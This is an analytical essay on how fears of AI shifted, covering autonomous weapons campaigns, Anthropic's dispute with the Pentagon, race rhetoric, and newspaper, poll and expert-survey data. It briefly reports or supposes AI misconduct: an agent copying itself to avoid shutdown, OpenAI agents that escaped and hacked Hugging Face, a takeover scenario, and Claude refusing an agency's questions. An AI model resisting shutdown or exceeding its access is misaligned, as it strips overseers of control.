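Other people came to fear military AI because of particular weapons, and most of them want a treaty. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Once a person switches on one of these weapons, it picks its target and attacks without anyone's approval. The person may not know what it will hit, or when or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such a weapon does not have to look like a robot or even use AI, and that a remotely piloted drone may leave every decision about choosing targets and attacking to people.

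In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, would need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had warned about a year earlier that AI might destroy humanity, also signed the letter while still holding that fear.

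The institute and Stuart Russell also made a science-fiction film, *Slaughterbots*, which they showed at a UN meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In the short film, a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. The film encourages fear of the people who buy and use the machine. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, objected that the plot depended on governments mass-producing such drones and nobody developing a defence. Russell and three colleagues disputed both points.

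In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's contract to work on Project Maven, drone-footage software that the Pentagon was already using. The letter read, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's conduct for some years, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Maven as a case of machines choosing targets faster than people can check, though the article it relies on describes military staff using Maven to find targets.

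Fear of autonomous weapons and fear of rogue AI concern different failures, though they are easy to confuse. If an officer sends up a drone to hit anything that looks like a tank to its sensors, it may destroy a farmer's tractor hours later. The drone did what the officer set it to do, and would have returned if anyone had recalled it. The fault lies with people who let a machine make a judgement that the laws of war require of them, such as whether a target is a civilian. By contrast, an online shop's AI agent that copies itself to avoid a shutdown works against the engineers' attempt to stop it. A reliable off switch would solve much of that problem, but it would not have saved the tractor, because nobody knew the drone had mistaken it for a tank.

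Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that never made mistakes. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants to ban those whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people. A Red Cross expert said that weapons that target people reduce a human life to data and sensor readings.

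The frames share vocabulary, however. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in a 2025 submission that autonomous weapons "entail the loss of human control", meaning that people give up control over the use of force. A Human Rights Watch official refers to the weapons' "existential dangers" in the group's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Such phrases make it even harder to count how often each frame appears in news reports.

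States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026 they agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states favoured binding rules. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. Campaigners blamed the outcome mainly on Russia, and also on the United States, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

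Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. The landmine treaty has saved many lives, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say armies have used such drones in a few places but not yet widely. Outsiders often can't tell whether a person approved a particular strike.

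### New rules, new names

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still barred customers from using its tools to develop weapons or hurt people. By the end of the year it was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

On February 4, 2025, Google withdrew the promise it had made after the Maven protest. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. He is one of the few people whose public statements seem to show the change the common account describes, although Google's new principles do not endorse autonomous weapons. By December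 2025, the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini model to its staff.

A week after Google's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons and leave aside bias and free speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with orders to test American models for security risks and to examine foreign ones. On July 23 the White House published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*, which opens with the statement that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

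These documents show that officials had dropped "safety" as a slogan and were now talking about rivalry, but governments continued to pay for some of the research that "safety" had described. The British institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research the month after its American counterpart changed its name. The American plan also called for research on how to understand and control AI, partly because armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

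The dates also don't point to a single cause, and these changes could have happened even if no one had stopped fearing superintelligence. OpenAI changed its policy under President Biden, a year before Vance spoke, and military customers were offering AI companies a great deal of money. The American institute changed its name after an election brought in a government hostile to regulation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

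Anthropic also took a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and its model Claude was soon running on classified networks. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei did not object to such weapons in principle. He said they might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

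TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon's spokesman had said that it wanted neither and that it objected to a supplier setting the limits. Talks with Anthropic broke down on February 27. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks, with limits it described as similar. On March 3 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ruled under two laws that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", which let him keep its products out of defence contracts.

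Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers interference by "any person". The appeals judges also thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public warnings about AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, which remained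 in force.

The government told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government feared that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Both sides were arguing about control of AI. Anthropic wanted a person to control each weapon, while the Pentagon wanted to be sure that no company could control its soldiers' tools. The dispute had little to do with AI escaping human control. Anthropic also shares the Pentagon's belief that America should stay ahead of China.

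### Does talk of a race create the race?

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Officials who believe there is a race become less willing to share safety research and more likely to see a threat in whatever the other side does, which may start a real race. Developers would then neglect safety, and the winner would hold too much power over everyone else. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing towards superintelligence.

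The Manhattan Project shows how such a belief can persist after the reasons for it are gone. American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Almost everyone carried on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left the project for that reason.

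Scholars of international relations call the wider process securitisation. Leaders declare that something threatens their people's survival, and if the public or other officials accept this, governments can take measures that they could not otherwise justify. The response to a danger can depend more on how people classify it than on how many it kills. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a coal plant near a border that kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody expects that country to bomb the plant, but people would expect a military response if a missile killed five.

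The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who in 2023 examined ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and AI. He found that the great powers tended to fail when each saw a threat to its own nation, and did better when they agreed that all of humanity was in danger. By the essay's count, Aschenbrenner wrote "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. This count is weak evidence about his reasoning, because he discusses humanity's self-destruction at some length without always using the word. Sears's history is better evidence, though states may find it easier to speak for humanity when they have little to give up, as with the ozone layer, where industry had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it. Sears lists biological weapons as a partial success, yet the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them and then secretly ran the largest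 biological weapons programme in history.

The Anthropic case is an example of exceptional measures. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) says the ruling may let the government use a power associated with countering hostile suppliers against American companies that limit their technology in ways that hinder the government.

Critics also complain that the security argument has borrowed from fiction. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction". In that scenario, published in 2025, America and China race to build superintelligence, and in one of two endings machines take over. The description is fair, but states could still behave as the scenario describes.

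Defenders of the military view reply that rivalry exists whatever people call it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. Similarly, if an American president stopped talking about a race, China would still plan to lead the world in AI, and America would still restrict China's access to advanced chips.

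This reply answers the claim that rhetoric creates the rivalry, but not that it makes the rivalry worse. Even bitter rivals can agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, when they signed a treaty restricting their missile defences so that neither would think it could survive a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that treaty as a model.

A country that was ahead in AI would need to convince the others that it would not use its lead to crush them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that it could instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and let those countries verify this. It could not yet do either with much confidence, because training does not reliably make AI systems behave as intended and inspectors have no dependable way to check them. A government that is unsure it can control its own AI can't credibly promise other countries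 that the AI will respect their sovereignty.

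## Has public fear moved from rogue machines to companies and weapons?

Few pollsters asked about AI before 2015, so the longest record of attitudes to it comes from newspapers. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and mid-2016, and found more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

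### Thirty years of one newspaper

Three paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, read each paragraph. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how hopeful or gloomy it was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One item on the list was losing control of AI, for which Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples, so this label covers the fear of rogue machines that is supposed to have faded. An article counted as expressing a fear if at least one of its paragraphs had that label.

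The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control over AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of Fast and Horvitz's study. Fear that AI would destroy jobs also rose sharply towards the end, as did hope that it would improve medicine. Fast and Horvitz do not list fear of military AI among the clear increases. Over the 30 years, hopeful articles outnumbered gloomy ones by two or three to one.

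They also checked which of the newspaper's subject keywords accompanied AI more often than chance would predict. In the late 1980s these included "space weapons", because reporters connected AI with President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, which critics had nicknamed "Star Wars". Science fiction was linked with AI in every period, most strongly in the early 1990s. Chess stood out in the late 1990s, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Vacuum cleaners and drones came next, followed by search engines. The list for 2010 to 2015 includes both "start-ups" and "doomsday".

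For 1956 to 1986, the newspaper offered only short summaries of its articles. Of these, 40 mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. In the 1950s the robots were mostly missiles, and one summary called the guided missile "the almost human robot of the skies". In the 1960s and 1970s they were usually spacecraft. The first article expressing concern about AI and jobs appeared in the early 1980s, as did the first report of a robot arm killing a factory worker.

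Contrary to the common account, weapons came first, and science fiction peaked some 40 years after the missiles. Reporters wrote most often about losing control of AI when companies were already selling it, in the years of Google's self-driving cars. They were also writing more about lost jobs, so one worry did not replace the other.

The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, an average of fewer than eight a year, so in a year with few AI articles, two or three more could change the share a good deal. Fast and Horvitz also accepted a label if just one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on fear of military AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it accepted did not express the fear. Requiring two ticks removed all the errors but also excluded 41 percent of the genuine examples. Fast and Horvitz report no such check for loss of control.

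Labelling errors probably did not create the rise, though. Errors spread evenly over the years would make a threefold increase look smaller. The workers also labelled old and new paragraphs in the same project, so a change over time in what readers mean by losing control cannot explain the rise.

A more serious limit is that a label shows only that a fear appeared in a paragraph, not that the reporter or anyone else shared it. A 2015 article explained why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried, and a 2009 article described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Coverage of AI began to climb soon after a front-page story about a meeting on the subject at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that held the meeting, so part of what he later measured was the press's interest in his own work.

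To see whether ordinary people followed the same path, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise the fear in Reddit posts that mentioned AI. The fear rose there too between 2010 and 2015. Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public, but their posts extend the evidence beyond journalists.

### Later studies of the news

Imbrie and colleagues found that coverage of AI shifted from killer robots in 2015 to a gold rush in 2018. That fits the common account for those three years, but warnings took up a larger share of coverage again after ChatGPT appeared.

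Anthis and colleagues covered 2018 to 2024 and held their interviews in 2021 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. They used software to group the articles and posts by topic, rather than starting from a list of fears, and asked AI professionals what the topics meant to them. They found people arguing about whether abilities come from careful design or emerge in very large systems, whether an AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow or speed up development.

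None of these arguments requires a choice between fearing rogue machines and fearing companies or weapons. A translator who fears for her income and a philosopher who fears extinction may both want to slow AI down. The changes researchers can detect also depend on the categories they choose. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Fabrizio Gilardi and others that proposes four narratives about AI: existential risk, enthusiasm for faster development, immediate harm to society, and a balance of risks. None of these is specific to weapons, so researchers counting them could not detect a shift towards military concerns.

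### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Polls cover a shorter period but record people's own answers. Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 Americans in spring 2015 and asked how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. It asked 805 people the same question in January 2023.

In April 2023 YouGov began asking Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question that November in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) give later results. YouGov (2023) asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) covers every year since 2021, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of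 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, compares some answers with the previous year's.

| What people said | Pollster | Share, by date |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | Monmouth University Poll | 44% (2015), 55% (2023) |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (spring 2026) |
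| Robots or AI are among the likeliest causes of human extinction | YouGov, Britain | 5% (2016), 7% (2022), 17% (2023) |
| Machines that think for themselves will hurt jobs and the economy | Monmouth University Poll | 72% (2015), 73% (2023) |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (2025), 70% (2026) |
| Concerned that AI will cost them their job, hours or pay (workers only) | YouGov | 35% (July 2023), 35% (March 2024), 34% (August 2024), 35% (June 2025), 36% (spring 2026) |
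| Armed drones that decide which buildings to attack are a bad idea | Monmouth University Poll | 54% (2015), 63% (2023) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |

Between 2015 and 2023, Monmouth's polls found that worry that AI threatens human existence rose by 11 points, from a minority to a majority, while the share expecting harm to jobs rose by one point. These results do not fit a shift in fear from rogue machines to jobs. The 2023 sample had a margin of error of 5.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to account for the 11-point rise. The 2023 poll came two months before that year's open letter and four months before the extinction statement, so it could not reflect either.

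The change between the two years is more reliable than the level of worry in either year. Both times, interviewers asked the question about human existence after reading out a list of possible uses of AI, which included armed drones and machines in charge of safety at nuclear power stations. Hearing the list may have made people gloomier, but it would have done so in both years.

One detail of the 2015 poll fits the common account. Among Americans who had read or heard nothing about recent developments in AI, 47 percent were worried about human existence, compared with 44 percent of those who had heard a lot. The first group's worry can hardly have come from news about these developments. They may have been thinking of films, or they may not have thought of the danger until the interviewer mentioned it.

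Mentioning a danger seems to make people worry about it. In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general. Later in the same survey, 46 percent were concerned about AI causing it and 66 percent about nuclear weapons, although anyone who fears either of these should also fear the end of humanity in general. But YouGov found no sign that its earlier questions had pushed people towards fearing AI. Two of its polls that month both found 46 percent concerned about extinction by AI, despite different wording. The first, of 20,810 adults, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. The second, of 1,000 adult citizens, left this out and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible.

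The two pollsters disagree about which age groups are more worried. In January 2023 Monmouth found more worry among people over 55 (61 percent) than among those under 35 (46 percent). Three months later YouGov found more concern among adults under 30 (60 percent) than among those over 64 (30 percent). Some young people may have changed their minds in between, but a shift that large is unlikely. Monmouth telephoned randomly chosen people, while YouGov drew on a panel of volunteers, and polls of volunteers are known to get odd answers from young people. Changes in the national totals are more reliable than either pollster's figures by age.

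### The dip of 2025

Only YouGov's American series shows fear of extinction falling, by nine points between April 2023 and March 2025. Around the same time, governments were removing "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Someone who saw only those two results could reasonably think that the public had moved on from this fear.

Public fear had not shifted to jobs. The share of workers who feared for their own job, hours or pay stayed at 34 or 35 percent through this period. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025.

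The fear of extinction then came back, and other worries grew too. Between March and June 2025, concern about the end of the human race rose from 37 to 43 percent. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 40 to 47 percent, and the share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent. By spring 2026, some months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, concern about extinction was at 45 percent, nearly back to where it started.

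### What the arrival of chatbots did

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, which accounts for nearly all of the growth in concern that Pew's title suggests was gradual. The share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, while AI went from writing school essays to running software projects. The most recent figure, from June 2026, also predates that summer's incidents.

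In Britain, the share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction more than doubled over the same period. People could choose only three causes, and AI was the only one chosen more often than before. Nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) and pandemics (29 percent) were still chosen far more often than AI. The share of Britons who wanted the government to plan for threats from robots and AI also rose, from about 27 percent in 2016 to about 44 percent in 2022 and 64 percent in 2023, slightly more than the share who wanted plans for meteorites.

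YouGov took this British poll shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023, so it may have caught a brief reaction to the headlines. Even as fear of extinction was spreading, another YouGov survey found that 52 percent of Britons thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, when they heard about AI, while 17 percent thought first of an apocalypse.

General pessimism about AI predates these products. In 1987, the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm to society, and 39 percent expected more harm. When Monmouth repeated the question, 42 percent expected more harm in 2015 and 41 percent in 2023. The share expecting more good fell from 20 percent in 1987 to 11 percent in 2015 and 9 percent in 2023, as more people came to expect good and harm in equal amounts.

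Fear about jobs is harder to track, because people answer differently about the country and about themselves. More than twice as many people expect a shortage of jobs as fear losing their own. The share of employed Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 percent in 2025 to 30 percent in 2026. Answers to a similar YouGov question, which also mentions hours and pay, hardly changed in three years. Perhaps the word "obsolete" had begun to sound more realistic by 2026.

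### Opinion on military AI

Americans disliked the idea of AI weapons well before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. In a 2015 Monmouth poll, a majority said it was a bad idea to have armed drones that distinguish soldiers from civilians and decide which buildings to attack. By 2023 opposition had grown by nine percentage points. Over the same years, opinion of self-driving delivery trucks improved slightly and opinion of robot nurses hardly changed, so people had not turned against machines in general.

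Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults about military AI in a telephone survey in March 2026, about three weeks after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its contracts. 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36 percent supported it. Respondents were almost evenly split on surveillance for security purposes, with 45 percent in favour and 44 percent against.

The youngest and oldest adults disagreed about using AI in targeting. Members of Gen Z, born from 1997 on, opposed it by 69 to 24 percent, while the Silent Generation, born between 1928 and 1945, supported it by 47 to 32 percent. Young people's experience with chatbots probably doesn't explain the gap, which existed before chatbots were widely used. In 2015 Monmouth found that 61 percent of people under 35 opposed armed drones that choose targets, compared with 48 percent of those over 55. Many of those under 35 in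 2015 were Millennials, who are now in their thirties and forties, so being young may matter more than belonging to a particular generation.

Opposition is not quite the same as fear. People may object to a drone that picks its targets because they expect it to make mistakes, because they think only a person should decide to kill, or because they distrust the army that owns it. A YouGov question from spring 2026 gives some idea of how strongly people prefer human judgement. 53 percent said they trusted American military leaders more to decide on the use of deadly force, while 3 percent said they trusted the military's AI systems more. Another 16 percent trusted both equally, and the rest were unsure.

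Public concern about military AI also includes fear of what other countries will do with it. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that many Americans think other countries could use AI to harm people. A voter with that worry might want her country to have the best AI in the world, even if she opposes letting AI choose targets. None of the repeated questions in the table is about rival states, so the table cannot show whether this fear has grown.

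### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about human survival in September 2026, during a scare that followed the news of OpenAI's escaped agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* between September 13 and 15. According to The Blaze, 17 percent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of this and 26 percent a moderate one. That adds up to 63 percent, or 37 percent without those who answered "moderate". "Moderate" could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a thousand to another, and it is a natural choice for someone who is unsure.

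Another poll that autumn found a similar result with different wording. In an Ipsos survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent), eliminating many jobs (65 percent) and increasing economic inequality (54 percent).

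In the CBS News poll of 2,051 people from September 16 to 18, more respondents worried about harm by AI's users than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September release with the same title as the one in March, 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity concerned them more, and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents did.

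This result does not prove that fear of rogue machines had given way to fear of the people who own them. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38 percent of them very concerned. Since 33 percent chose autonomous agents as the greater danger, at least 40 percent were concerned about survival but did not choose agents. Some of them may have been imagining terrorists with an AI-designed virus. Others were presumably worried about both dangers and had to pick one.

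The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45 percent in spring and Quinnipiac's 73 percent is partly due to how the polls asked about extinction. YouGov's respondents could answer "not sure", and 18 percent did. Among those who gave an opinion, about 55 percent were concerned. YouGov also asked about AI ending the human race, a stronger claim than Quinnipiac's wording, that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. The summer's events probably explain some of the remaining difference, but only repeating one of these questions could show how much.

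Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Democrats are more worried about both machines and business. In the Ipsos poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality.

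### Differences between countries

Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people in each of five countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain), with a margin of error of about two points (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026). Depending on the country, 55 to 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The French figure was 62.3 percent, almost the same as the American one, and only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried (Loupia, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, 2026).

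Americans do stand out for the share who thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which was 17 percent. The average across the six countries was 12 percent, so the average for the other five must have been about 11. In each country, between 22 and 33 percent thought the risk was very low or nonexistent.

People in Madrid or Toronto may have held these views for years before anyone asked them, although Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes the results as a panic that began in Silicon Valley and spread through the West. The same article reports that respondents were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them, so people abroad also have a commercial fear alongside the fear of extinction.

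Countries differ more over the race to develop AI than over pausing its development. Support for a pause ranged only from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. In several countries a majority would accept falling behind others if that made AI safer, but almost half of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States must not fall behind, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

All six are rich Western countries, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the world. In late 2021, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries whether products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China, 78 percent agreed, compared with 35 percent in the United States. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population, but the sample alone is unlikely to explain a 43-point gap. The common account describes a change in Western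 opinion, and people elsewhere may never have shared the initial fear of rogue machines.

### Replacement or accumulation

The public's fears have accumulated since 2015. Monmouth's polls show this most directly, because each poll put both questions to the same people. In 2015, 72 percent expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and 44 percent were worried that they could threaten human existence. These add up to 116 percent, so at least 16 percent of Americans held both views. In 2023 the figures were 73 and 55 percent, which raises the minimum to 28 percent.

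The actual overlap is probably larger, since people who worry about one danger of AI tend to worry about others. In the CBS poll of September 2026, those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. If worry about jobs were replacing other fears, they should have been less pessimistic about those effects.

Commercial and military concerns were not new either. By 2015, more Americans expected harm to jobs, or objected to drones that choose targets, than feared for humanity's existence, and this was still true in 2023. Fear of extinction narrowed the gap but was still less common in YouGov's spring 2026 poll, in which 45 percent were concerned about the end of the human race, 72 percent about AI creating harmful weapons and 76 percent about it replacing jobs.

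By early June 2026, 27 percent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The evidence from before 2015 is too thin to rule out that fear of companies and weapons had already replaced fear of rogue machines. Monmouth's first poll came just after Hawking's and Musk's warnings, so its 44 percent may not represent what people thought when they knew AI mainly from films. The share who feared rogue machines in 1990 may have been smaller or larger. However, the newspapers connected robots with missiles decades before anyone could buy an AI product, which is evidence against one fear simply replacing the other.

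Of these fears, fear of the companies themselves has the shortest polling record. CBS News (2026) reported in May that large majorities of Americans thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and replace workers. In YouGov's spring poll, 74 percent were concerned about power becoming concentrated in technology companies, about as many as were concerned about weapons. Neither pollster gave earlier figures for these questions, so it is unclear whether this suspicion is new or as old as the worry about jobs.

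## Have AI experts changed their minds?

If working with real AI systems dispels fears that people got from films, AI researchers should have lost those fears first. Records of their views on machine takeover also go back further than those of the public's views, although the early records are patchy.

In 1973 the Edinburgh computer scientist Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American colleagues who worked on or near machine intelligence. He asked them about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his account of the results. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie did not say how many people answered this question. Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enrich human culture,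 according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. But a large minority of specialists took the danger seriously some 50 years before ChatGPT, when almost none of them expected human-level machines within ten years.

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers, convened a panel of prominent researchers to consider the field's long-term effects. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They linked the public's fears to novels and films, and one group of panellists wanted scientists to explain how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel also discussed criminals and hostile governments using AI to study and attack their victims, though it knew of no such case. Horvitz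 and Selman wrote that AI scientists at the time openly called their field's progress "somewhat disappointing".

The panel was not a survey, and its members may not represent other researchers. According to AAAI, the panelists include Oren Etzioni, who wrote the 2016 article dismissing fears of superintelligence, and Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to take part in the best-known survey on the subject.

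Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity. On average, the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors gave 8 percent to "existential catastrophe", members of a Greek AI association gave it 6 percent, and people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford gave it 24 percent. The average for all 170 respondents was 18 percent, but 72 of them came from the Oxford conferences, where 65 percent of those invited replied, compared with 10 percent of the Greek association's members. The overall average is therefore weighted towards people who had chosen to attend AGI conferences, and may not represent AI experts in general.

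### One question over seven years

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 took part (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some participants estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent, so half gave 5 percent or more. The mean was 16 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

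The median answer to this question was also 5 percent in 2022. In 2016, AI Impacts found the same median for a similar question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The typical researcher's estimate of the danger stayed the same over the seven years between the first survey and the third, even though AI went from beating a Go champion to writing essays on request.

The averages moved more, but in no consistent direction. Researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 14 percent in 2022 and 9 percent in 2023. The 2023 figure was close to the 8 percent given a decade earlier by the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The share who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT and the extinction statement both appeared in that period.

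Researchers did change their minds about timing. In 2022 they collectively forecast a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. A year later, they forecast the same chance by 2047. Even the revised forecasts could be far too slow. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI solved one in 2026.

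AI Impacts also found that small changes in wording made a large difference. Researchers gave machines an even chance of taking over all tasks by 2047, but of taking over all occupations only by 2116. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would lead to extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10 percent, twice the median for AI causing the same outcome in any way. The estimate for loss of control should not be higher, since it is only one of those ways, and Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland.

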